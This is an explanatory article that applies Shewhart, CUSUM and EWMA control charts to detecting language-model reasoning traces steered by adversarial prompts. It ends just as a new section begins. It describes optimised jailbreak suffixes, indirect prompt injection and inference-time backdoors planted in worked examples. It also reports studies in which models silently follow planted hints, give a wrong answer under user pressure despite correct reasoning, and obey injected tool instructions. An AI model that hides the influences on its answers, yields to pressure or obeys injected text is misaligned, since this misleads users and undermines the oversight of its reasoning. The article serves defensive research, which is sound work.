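# Detecting manipulated reasoning in language models with change-point and control-chart methods

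## Reasoning traces, steering prompts and control charts

Control charts and change-point methods are statistical tools for deciding when a stream of measurements has stopped behaving normally. Factories have used them for about a century to catch machines that drift out of adjustment. In 2026 researchers applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, hoping to catch prompts that attackers write to push a model's reasoning towards an answer they have chosen.

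Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. A steered trace is one that an adversarial prompt has pushed towards an answer or action the attacker wants. Steered traces tend to read well, which makes them hard to spot by reading. In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the probabilities the model had assigned to each piece of text while writing, rather than the wording. They argued that a fluent but planted line of reasoning should be likely given the attacker's prompt and very unlikely without it. To be useful in practice, a control chart would have to detect that difference reliably without raising too many false alarms.

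### How a model writes its trace

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This text includes the operator's system instructions, the user's request, any documents the model has fetched, and the trace up to that point.

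The token probability is the number the model gave to the token that actually came next. In symbols it is $P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, where $x$ is the input, $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the trace and $r_{<t}$ is everything in the trace before it. Multiplying these numbers along the trace gives the probability of the whole trace. Park and colleagues then write the probability of a trace $r$ and an answer $y$ together as

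$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\cdot P(y \mid x, r).$$

The last factor is the attacker's opening. The model computes its answer with the trace in view, so anyone who can steer $r$ has gone a long way towards steering $y$. (How far a written trace really accounts for the answer is a matter of faithfulness, which needs experiments of its own.)

A made-up arithmetic problem shows what steering can look like. A library has 6 shelves with 14 books on each, and readers borrow 19 books. How many are left?

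| Step | Normal trace | Steered trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six shelves of 14 books make 6 × 14 = 84 books. | Six shelves of 14 books make 6 × 14 = 84 books. |
| 2 | Readers borrow 19, so 84 − 19 = 65 are left. | Readers borrow 19, so 84 − 19 = 65 are left. |
| 3 | The answer is 65. | One volume on each shelf is a catalogue and does not count as a book, so 6 come off. |
| 4 | | 65 − 6 = 59. The answer is 59. |

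The fault in the steered trace is a premise about catalogues that is not in the question; every calculation is correct. The change point, where the process producing the text changes, is at the start of step 3. The two traces are identical before that point.

The token probabilities can differ sharply at that point. Suppose that after step 2 the undisturbed model gives the token "The" a probability of 0.8 and the token "One" a probability of 0.001. With the steering prompt in its input, the same model might give "One" a probability of 0.9. The gap can narrow once the text contains "One volume on each shelf is a", because the rest of the sentence is then easier to predict even without the steering prompt. The evidence of steering is therefore spread unevenly across the tokens.

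### Three routes into the trace

An attacker can append an optimised string to a request. A search program builds the string by trying out tokens and keeping those that make the attacker's desired response more likely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, gathered 1,012 such prompts from five families of attack, all meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Early strings looked like gibberish, and a filter for improbable text could stop many of them. Newer search methods also select for fluency, and their strings can be about as probable, on average, as ordinary prompts.

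Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector runs over the prompt and looks for the change point where the appended string begins. Their results therefore bear on steered traces only indirectly. They show that a control chart can work on a stream of token measurements from a language model, but a chart that works on an attacker's text could still fail on text the model wrote.

Hostile text can also reach the model through material it reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a retrieved document. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the user may be honest and the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. In the library example, the model might look up the library's website and find a planted line about catalogues. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test this case and list it as future work.

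The third route is through worked examples and system instructions. People often put a few solved problems into a prompt to show the model how to proceed. An attacker who controls those examples can insert a bad step and tie it to a trigger, a phrase that causes the same bad step when it appears in a later question. A corrupted system instruction can have the same effect. Park and colleagues call both variants an "inference-time backdoor" because they leave the model's parameters unchanged, whereas a training-time backdoor comes from poisoned training data. The attacker needs a position between the user and the model, such as a third-party service that relays prompts to a commercial model, or a customised version of such a model. Park and colleagues tested their detector on this kind of steering. It also fits the library example most closely, since the prompt would contain a few solved problems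 that each subtract something per shelf, followed by a question about shelves.

### Shewhart's limits

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the control chart in 1924. His book *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) explains the idea behind it using handwriting. When someone writes the letter *a* repeatedly and tries to make each one identical, no two come out the same, but they stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from someone else's. Similarly, Shewhart considers a process controlled when it varies within limits that can be predicted from past experience.

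*What are Control Charts?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes a chart on which the user plots each measurement in order around a centre line at the mean under normal conditions, with a control limit above and another below. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the mean and are called "three-sigma limits". If the measurements follow a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of them, or about one in 370, will fall outside the limits even when nothing is wrong. When a point falls outside, the user looks for what Shewhart called an assignable cause. In one of his cases, a chart of 204 measurements of insulation resistance, taken in order and grouped in fours, had points outside the limits, and the search found causes that engineers could remove.

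Control limits need not be set at three sigma. NIST calls a risk of two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number", which depends on how many wasted searches the people in charge will accept. The one-in-370 figure also assumes a normal distribution. If the data are instead a skewed count that averages 0.8, the probability of crossing the upper limit by chance is 0.009, several times the nominal 0.001 or so. Measurements on tokens are usually skewed too, since a model is nearly certain of many tokens and badly wrong about a few, so a three-sigma limit on a reasoning trace has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

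### What a running total adds

Shewhart's basic rule tests each point separately. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this works for large, abrupt shifts but ignores the information in recent points. A small but lasting shift can stay inside the limits for a very long time.

This example uses ten values from a simulated series in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990). The target is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The process is normal up to observation 10, and from observation 11 the mean is higher by about one standard deviation.

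| Observation | Value | Plain running total | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.135 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.198 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.274 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.855 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.817 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.887 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 1.166 |
| 17 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 1.224 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 1.393 |
| 19 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 1.245 |

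The largest single value is 2.6, so no point crosses a three-sigma limit and a Shewhart chart gives no signal. The plain running total, however, reaches 11.3 by observation 19, because nearly every value after the shift adds to it.

A plain total is a poor alarm, though, because it also wanders when nothing is wrong, and it wanders further the longer it runs. The standard fix is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. At every step, it subtracts a small allowance (half a standard deviation in the table) from the deviation before adding it to the total, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Normal data then pull the total back down, and only a sustained run of high values can raise it to the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at observation 16.

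The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, gives the newest value the most weight and older values geometrically less. In the table, each new average is a quarter of the new value plus three quarters of the old average. With Lucas and Saccucci's limits of ±1.134, the EWMA also signals at observation 16. Lowering the weight on the newest value makes the chart behave more like a CUSUM, while raising it to 1 gives Shewhart's chart, which uses only the newest value.

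The best chart for a reasoning trace depends on the shape of the disturbance. An odd proper name in an unmanipulated trace produces one spike, which a CUSUM can tolerate without raising an alarm if its threshold is high enough. The catalogue sentence in the library example should produce a run of raised values, which Page designed the CUSUM to detect. A Shewhart chart is better suited to a steering prompt that affects only one token (a bare "59" where "65" should stand). Industrial users often run the two charts together to catch both kinds of disturbance.

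Machine-learning researchers had already used CUSUM charts, sometimes under the name "Page–Hinkley test". *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check whether an image classifier's stated probabilities still match how often the predicted event occurs. Each observation is a prediction on one image, and the stream has no fixed end. A detector of steered reasoning instead treats each token or step as an observation and each trace as a separate, short stream, which affects how the detector should be scored.

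### Measures of success

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal traces that the detector flags, and recall is the share of steered traces that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is informative without the other. The false-alarm rate also depends on which normal traces are used to set the threshold, and how many. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, sets its threshold from 50 clean traces. Each trace then accounts for two percentage points, which is too coarse to establish a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, let alone 0.1 per cent.

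AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately chose ordinary prompts that were about as improbable, on average, as the fluent attacks. Average improbability was then close to guessing, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models they tried.

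A detector can have a good AUROC and still be impractical to use. In one of Park and colleagues' comparisons, on questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning, a rival method had an AUROC of 0.82 but caught only 17 per cent of the attacks when false alarms were held to 5 per cent. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many at which the detector would flag a large part of normal traffic, whereas a working system needs a threshold that keeps false alarms low.

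Two further measures come from quality control, and both are counted in observations. The average run length is the mean number of observations before an alarm. On normal data any alarm is false, so a longer run length is better. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, and it should be short. In the ten-point series, the alarm came at the sixth shifted observation.

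*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the charts on these terms. On normal data, a three-sigma Shewhart chart runs for 370 observations on average before a false alarm, and a common CUSUM setting runs for 465. After a shift of one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes 43.9 observations on average to signal, and the CUSUM takes 10.4. The CUSUM therefore raises fewer false alarms and detects small shifts sooner. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, taking 2.0 observations on average compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM.

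These industrial settings give few false alarms in a factory but too many when applied to every token in a reasoning trace. Suppose a normal trace has 1,000 tokens and each has a one-in-370 chance of crossing a limit, independently of the others. The chance of no alarm in the whole trace is then $(1 - 0.0027)^{1000}$, or about 7 per cent, so the chart would flag about 93 per cent of harmless traces.

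Tokens are also not independent, which can make false alarms more frequent. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed to average 200 observations between false alarms. When each value keeps half of the previous value's deviation from the mean, the average falls to 38.

Detection delay matters most when the detector runs while the model is writing and could stop the model. Park and colleagues score the trace after the model has finished, so a late alarm within the trace does no harm. Short steered passages are still a problem. Steps 3 and 4 of the library example come to a few dozen tokens, and a statistic that needs more than that to reach its threshold will miss the attack.

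### Unusual and manipulated

A control chart tests only whether a system's behavior has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes that people who run language models should ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether a given answer is good. Xie considers a long stream of completed conversations, each reduced to a score. An alarm might go off when the model starts refusing more requests after an update. A detector of steered traces instead looks for a change within a single trace, token by token. Both detectors work on numbers and have no access to what the text means.

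Some monitors instead judge the meaning of the text. Such a monitor may be a person or a second language model. LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, is a language model that decides whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that it took about half a second per prompt on a high-end processor, whereas their own detector reuses probabilities that the main model has already computed. They also point out that an attacker can optimise a string against both the guard and the main model.

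Step 3 of the steered trace is plainly suspect when compared with the question, which does not mention catalogues. A monitor that looked only for contradictions or arithmetic errors within the trace would miss it, because a planted step can be consistent with everything around it. Park and colleagues make this criticism of Chain-of-Scrutiny, the rival method with the 17 per cent recall, which checks whether the reasoning is consistent.

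The statistical detector has the opposite blind spot, because token probabilities don't show who added a sentence to the prompt or whether the user wanted it there. If an honest user had written into the question, "One volume on each shelf is a catalogue, which does not count," the steered trace and its answer of 59 would be correct. The third step would still be likely with that sentence and unlikely without it, and the token probabilities might look much as they did under attack.

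A rare language, a specialist subject or an operator's unusual house style can also cause a false alarm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that harmless prompts unlike the calibration sample could set off their detector. They advise checking false alarms separately across languages and subjects, and pairing the detector with a classifier that judges meaning. Shewhart allowed for a few points falling outside the limits in the long run even when nothing has changed. Engineers used his charts to decide when to inspect a machine. For a reasoning trace, the equivalent is for a person or another model to check step 3 against the question and find out where the catalogues came from.

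## Checking that steering leaves a mark in the trace

The catalogues are easy to find in step 3 of the library example because the model wrote them down. But an attack could also produce the answer 59 without leaving such a sentence, and a detector that uses only the trace would then have little or nothing to detect.

Open steering puts the attacker's material into the trace. The model repeats the planted claim, or writes that the prompt suggests 59, and reasons from there. Silent steering changes the reasoning without leaving any mention of the cause in the trace. For example, the model might read an ambiguous word differently or skip a check it would normally make. Answer-only steering changes only the answer after the reasoning. The library trace would still end with "65 are left", but the answer below it would be 59.

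A control chart on token probabilities should do best on open steering, since a sentence about catalogues is very unlikely without the attacker's prompt. The worked-example attacks in Park and colleagues' tests are open steering, because the bad step has to appear in the trace for the attack to work. A chart can catch silent steering only if many small shifts add up before the trace ends. If answer-only steering leaves the trace unchanged, a chart that stops at the end of the trace will flag it no more often than normal traces. Catching it then requires a different tool that compares the trace's conclusion with the answer.

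### Hints planted in exam questions

Most of the evidence on how often each case occurs comes from one experimental design. Researchers take a multiple-choice question, add a hint that points to a wrong option, and collect the runs in which the model switches to that option. They then check whether the trace mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used an early version on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, with biases such as reordered answer options. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that the models often picked the option the bias favoured, and that their explanations never mentioned the reordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on one suite of tasks.

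Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used six types of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. The questions came from MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Traces that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the share of traces that mentioned doing so stayed below 2 per cent.

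Those figures suggest that models usually don't acknowledge the hints they follow. Young then repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and got a different result. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, which made 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the one the hint pointed to, which happened in 20 to 45 per cent of hinted runs, depending on the model. A judge model found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 influenced traces, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

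The measured rate depends heavily on the counting method. Young's judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace that contained telltale phrases, sent only the rest to judges, and gave a rate of 82.6 per cent. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, Young's judge gave 53.9 per cent and the second method 97.3 per cent. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's view. The higher figure is more relevant to a detector built on token probabilities, because words about a professor are improbable without the hint whether or not the model relied on them. However, a model that mentions the professor and then rejects the advice leaves much the same mark as one that follows it.

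Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 hint-following runs from the same data by where keywords for the hint appeared. The keywords were in both the trace and the answer in 32.4 per cent of runs, only in the trace in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. About 88 per cent of traces therefore contained a keyword, while two-thirds of the answers did not. That 88 per cent may overstate how many traces mention the hint, because the keyword lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which turn up in traces for other reasons. Paraphrases that the keywords missed would make the figure too low.

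Medical questions show a similar split between trace and answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one false sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a made-up clinical finding that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. The assertion worked better on all three models tested. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the wrong option 49 per cent of the time after an assertion and 21 per cent after a made-up finding. On a subset of 1,153 questions, including runs in which the model resisted, the false sentence went unmentioned in 2 to 19 per cent of traces and in 10 to 93 per cent of final responses. Models mentioned the assertion less often than the finding, even though it was the more effective attack.

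*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Across eight types of cue and six open models, they estimated that a cue changed the answer without being mentioned in 16 to 23 per cent of runs, depending on the model. For cues that offered unauthorised information, the estimate for Qwen3-4B was 45 per cent. They multiplied the rate of influence by the rate of non-mention to get these figures, which is correct only if the two are independent. Young's judge, however, found that models acknowledged unauthorised-information cues more often than any other type, at 79.4 per cent. Because the results differ so much, a builder has to measure the share of silent steering on the model in question rather than take it from the literature.

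### Marks without a mention

A trace that omits the hint can still reveal the manipulation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made this point in August 2025 in reply to the hint experiments. Its researchers gave models clues to questions that were otherwise infeasible, and tested whether an automated monitor could detect from the trace that a model was using one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect the clue's use.

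Whether the model needs its chain of thought explains much of the disagreement. A model can copy the letter B from a hint without writing anything down, but getting from "one volume on each shelf is a catalogue" to 59 is much harder without writing out a subtraction. On METR's evidence, a detector of steered traces should be most useful against attacks that require the model to reason through several steps, and least useful against attacks that name an answer.

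In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test itself. A short written narrative must leave out most of what a model computes, so they regard a trace that omits the hint as incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The hint also appeared much more often when models had larger inference budgets.

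For a control chart, whether the unmentioned hint changes the text matters more than the dispute over the word "faithful". Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with a method they call transplant resampling. They gave MMLU questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points, and chose one trace per question that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed the first sentence of each trace under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish the trace 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

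Since the new prompt contained no hint, only the pasted sentences could carry its influence. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the pasted part grew. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across their traces, the token "Wait", which often marks reconsideration, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

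They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to offer an interview based on résumés that differed only in names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Such biases almost never appear in a trace as a stated reason, but the types of sentence the model wrote accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, on average across eight résumés.

Silent steering can therefore change the text, and a CUSUM suits a gradual build-up better than a chart that tests each point separately. However, transplant resampling measures how far the sentences move the answer, not how improbable they are, and a trace could move the answer without containing improbable sentences. Macar and colleagues also note that the unhinted model did not immediately backtrack when it continued from the biased sentences, so they were presumably fairly ordinary for that model.

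The other problem is that an average difference may reveal little about a single trace. Suppose normal traces contain an average of five instances of "Wait" and steered traces contain 3.5, which is 30 per cent fewer, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events). A rule that flags every trace with three or fewer would catch 54 per cent of steered traces but wrongly flag 27 per cent of normal ones. A practical detector would have to combine many such weak signals.

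Trace length is another weak signal, and the direction of its change is inconsistent. After Yang and colleagues added misleading cues, output became shorter on average in their three smaller models and longer in the three larger ones. Someone who calibrates a length rule on a small model could get the direction wrong on a larger one.

The type of attack also affects when the influence builds up. Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a version of the transplant test on 40 silent medical traces from the same 14-billion-parameter model. With a made-up finding, the chance of the wrong answer typically reached one half about 35 per cent of the way through the trace. With a bare assertion, it reached one half at 72 per cent, which would leave much less text in which to detect the influence with a running total. They had no matched clean traces, so part of the late rise may be the model settling on an answer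 near the end, as it would in any trace.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked for answer-only steering by putting models under conversational pressure. After a model answered a question, the user applied pressure for eight more rounds, using tactics such as expressing doubt, claiming expertise, appealing to consensus and suggesting a wrong answer, but never offered new evidence. Each of the three main test sets had 700 questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models tested. It read only the trace and recorded which option the reasoning had reached.

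In one case, the question was where in the throat a certain tissue is found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and correctly concluded C, but then answered D.

For every question that a model initially answered correctly, Li and colleagues found the first round in which its answer was wrong. The table gives the share of these rounds in which the trace still reached the correct conclusion. MT-Consistency is a set of general-knowledge questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

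| Model | MT-Consistency | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 50.7% of 67 flips | 50.0% of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 12.8% of 179 | 14.6% of 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.7% of 14 | 52.9% of 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B, native thinking off | 19.0% of 21 | 22.2% of 9 |

The samples for GPT-OSS and Gemma are too small to rank the models. The contrast within Qwen3-32B is better supported, and Li and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in all five sizes of Qwen3 they tried. They conclude that a separate reasoning channel creates the gap between trace and answer. Thinking also made the model more robust. On MT-Consistency, it flipped on 12 per cent of questions with thinking on and 30 per cent with it off, so the percentages in the first two rows describe different sets of questions. With thinking on, half of the flips were answer-only, which amounts to only 6 per cent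 of all questions.

The labels look sound, although Qwen3-32B was judging some of its own traces. As an independent check, GPT-4o re-read 100 of the traces that Li and colleagues had classed as right reasoning with a wrong answer. It extracted the same option from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. It did not have this difficulty with traces where both reasoning and answer were right, so traces under this kind of steering seem a little more equivocal than normal ones. A chart might detect that difference, but Li and colleagues did not compare token probabilities in traces with and without pressure.

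Just after the trace, where the answer begins, Qwen3-32B gave the correct letter the highest probability in 84 per cent of the answer-only cases they probed, but it then answered with a wrong letter. They suspect that the wrong option suggested by the user displaces the correct one late in the process. A chart that continued past the trace into the answer might detect an improbable letter, though this too is untested.

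Comparing the trace with the answer detects the problem more directly but does not fix it. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace's conclusion, the rewrite did harm in 56 per cent of the MT-Consistency cases where it was triggered and corrected the answer in 13 per cent. They attribute this to the trace containing both the attacker's option and the right one when it is written under pressure, so the model may pick up either.

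On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the trace was still correct at only 32 per cent of 25 first flips. Li and colleagues expected a low figure because the answer to such a problem is the last number in the reasoning. This fits METR's argument that the trace is most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

### Which steps the answer depends on

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested that dependence directly. They took traces that led to correct answers, corrupted one step (for example, by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32), deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. Their measure of confidence is the margin $m$, the gap between the model's raw score for the correct answer and its score for the best competitor, scaled so that different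 models are comparable. The score for a step is

$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

A score of 100 means the corruption removes the whole margin, and a score of 0 means it makes no difference. A negative score means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption.

On GSM8K, the average score was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. The answers to these arithmetic problems depended heavily on the written steps. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, the scores were 84 for DeepSeek, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, which still got 99 per cent of the puzzles right. Gemma's answers to these puzzles did not depend on its traces, so a normal-looking trace would be little evidence of whether anyone had tampered with the answer.

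Ye and colleagues also asked where in the trace corruption did the most damage. They place this "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 per cent of the way through and argue that later steps add little or nothing, but the horizons in their table range more widely, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. They acknowledge that when corrupting a step has little effect, the method cannot show whether the model ignored that step or the earlier steps were already enough. The three models are small, none is a reasoning model of the current type, and each task had 100 samples. The idea still matters for a detector, because an alarm late in a trace may point to text that had no effect on the answer, and a failed attack can leave as clear a mark as a successful one.

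### Exposure to injected instructions

An indirect prompt injection can make a model take harmful actions, such as sending an email, as well as give a wrong answer. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether signs of an injection exist inside the model even when its trace and actions do not reflect them. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use simulated tools for banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and a tool's output may contain an attacker's instructions. Four sets of tasks, four system instructions and six attacks gave 92 usable settings. They tested eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Seven of the models covered every setting, with about 61,600 planned runs each.

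Each turn at which the model was about to write counted as one case. Dong and colleagues labelled it positive if the latest tool output contained an injection, whether or not the model later obeyed. They then took the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next, just before the model produced its first token. A linear probe turns this list $\mathbf{h}$ into a score,

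$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b,$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that positive cases score higher.

Dong and colleagues trained the probes on eight settings and tested them on 16 whose tasks, attacks and system instructions were all new. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across the eight models, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. These figures are slightly generous because they come from each model's best layer, which was chosen using the test settings. But the signal is not fragile. A probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.909 with only 256 training examples, and one trained on the largest set reached 0.965 on unseen cases from two other benchmarks.

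The probes also detected injections under two adaptive attacks, with AUROCs from 0.956 to 1.000 on the two models tested. In one attack, a separate model repeatedly rewrote the injected text and kept the versions that took over the agent. In the other, the injected text included an instruction not to register the injection internally. Neither attack searched for text that would lower the probes' scores, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would work against an attacker who optimises against them.

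The written reasoning was a poorer guide. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 634 turns from Qwen3-8B in which the probe had detected an injection. GPT-5.4 saw only each turn's reasoning and action.

| Reasoning and action | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No consideration of the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Risk recognised, but no effective defence | 298 | 47.0% |
| Risk recognised and a safe action | 140 | 22.1% |

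In 69 per cent of turns, the trace contained some recognition of the risk, and the larger failure was that the model did not act on it. The first row includes 26 turns with no reasoning text, which no trace detector could have used. The other 170 are harder to classify, because a trace can omit the risk and still describe the attacker's task plainly, which a chart could catch as open steering. The shares come from a single small model in only two attack settings, the hardest from the banking and travel tasks, so they may not hold for models in general.

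A probe for exposure does not detect steering, either. Attacks succeeded in 24.1 per cent of the runs in which Qwen3-8B met an injection, but in 0.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, so an exposure alarm on GLM-5.2 would nearly always concern a failed attack. When Dong and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B probe to predict whether the attack would succeed, its AUROC fell to between 0.825 and 0.891. They also compared the probe scores with the models' beliefs about 128 candidate descriptions of the situation. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, which describes the input more than the model's later behaviour.

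The signal weakened as the model wrote. For Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC was 0.976 just before the reasoning began, 0.935 after it ended and 0.794 after the action. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 0.926, 0.837 and 0.712. A builder with access to hidden states should therefore check them before the first word of the trace, while builders who have only the text start with a weaker signal.

Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a defence. When its score was high, they started the model's reasoning with a short instruction to treat the tool output as untrusted and return to the user's task. In difficult settings this cut the attack success rate from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent on Qwen3-8B, so the trace's content did affect the action. Some of the remaining failures looked like answer-only steering. In these cases the model wrote out the correct distinction between the user's task and the injected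 one, then made a tool call that served the attacker.

### A paired pilot

None of these experiments gives the mix of open, silent and answer-only steering for a particular model and attack. A builder can estimate this mix before designing a chart by running the same questions with and without the steering prompt.

1. Choose questions that need several written steps, and use the kind of attack that the detector is meant to catch. Results from planted hints may not carry over to corrupted worked examples.
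2. Run each question clean, with the steering prompt, and with a harmless insertion of the same length in the same place. The harmless version shows how often any extra text changes the answer, and whether a detector reacts to a longer prompt rather than to an attack. Save the trace, the answer and the token probabilities.
3. Keep the questions where the answer moved to the attacker's target, and repeat the clean and steered runs ten times each. Linzmayer and Elhadad used ten samples per condition for their silent traces, and dropped any question on which the cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by 0.2 or less.
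4. Take one successfully steered trace per question. Have a judge model read the trace alone and record its conclusion, then record separately whether it states or paraphrases the planted material.
5. Label about 100 of the traces by hand and compare. Young's two methods differed by 13 percentage points overall, which is enough to change the outcome of a pilot.

The category should depend first on the trace's conclusion, because a model can mention the planted material, reject it in its reasoning and still give the attacker's answer.

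| Conclusion of the trace | Planted material in the trace | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | Yes | Open |
| Attacker's answer | No | Silent |
| Original answer | Yes or no | Answer-only |
| Unclear | Yes or no | Set aside and report the number |

The clean runs need the same check because some mismatch between trace and answer is normal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that make an error in the trace and correct it in the answer with no mention of the correction. Only the excess mismatch in the steered runs over the clean runs counts as evidence of an attack.

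Two hundred successfully steered traces are enough for a first estimate. If 10 per cent of them are answer-only, the 95 per cent margin of error is about four percentage points. At the influence rates in Young's experiment, getting 200 successes would take roughly 450 to 1,000 questions, plus spares to replace any that the repeats rule out. Testing a model that resists nearly every attack, as GLM-5.2 did, would take far more.

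The counts limit what a trace detector can achieve. Suppose the pilot finds 120 open, 50 silent and 30 answer-only cases, and a chart with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate catches 90 per cent of the open cases and 40 per cent of the silent ones. It would also flag one or two of the answer-only cases by chance. Its overall recall would be about 65 per cent, and even a perfect chart on the trace could hardly exceed 85 per cent. If most of the 200 cases were answer-only, the builder would do better to work on comparing traces with answers.

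## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

The library example suits a detector because steps 1 and 2 are normal, so a chart could take its centre line from them and signal when the catalogues appear. Other attacks may not leave any normal steps at the start. The model processes the hostile text before it writes anything, so that text can steer the trace from the first token. The trace might begin, "Each shelf holds 13 books and a catalogue, so there are 6 × 13 = 78 books," and then subtract the 19 borrowed books to reach 59.

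A trace steered from the first token contains no change point. A chart with a centre line set from the first 20 tokens would use steered text as its baseline and probably raise no alarm. A CUSUM adds up deviations from the first observation, so it can still detect the shift, but only if its reference comes from outside the trace.

### Where the reference can come from

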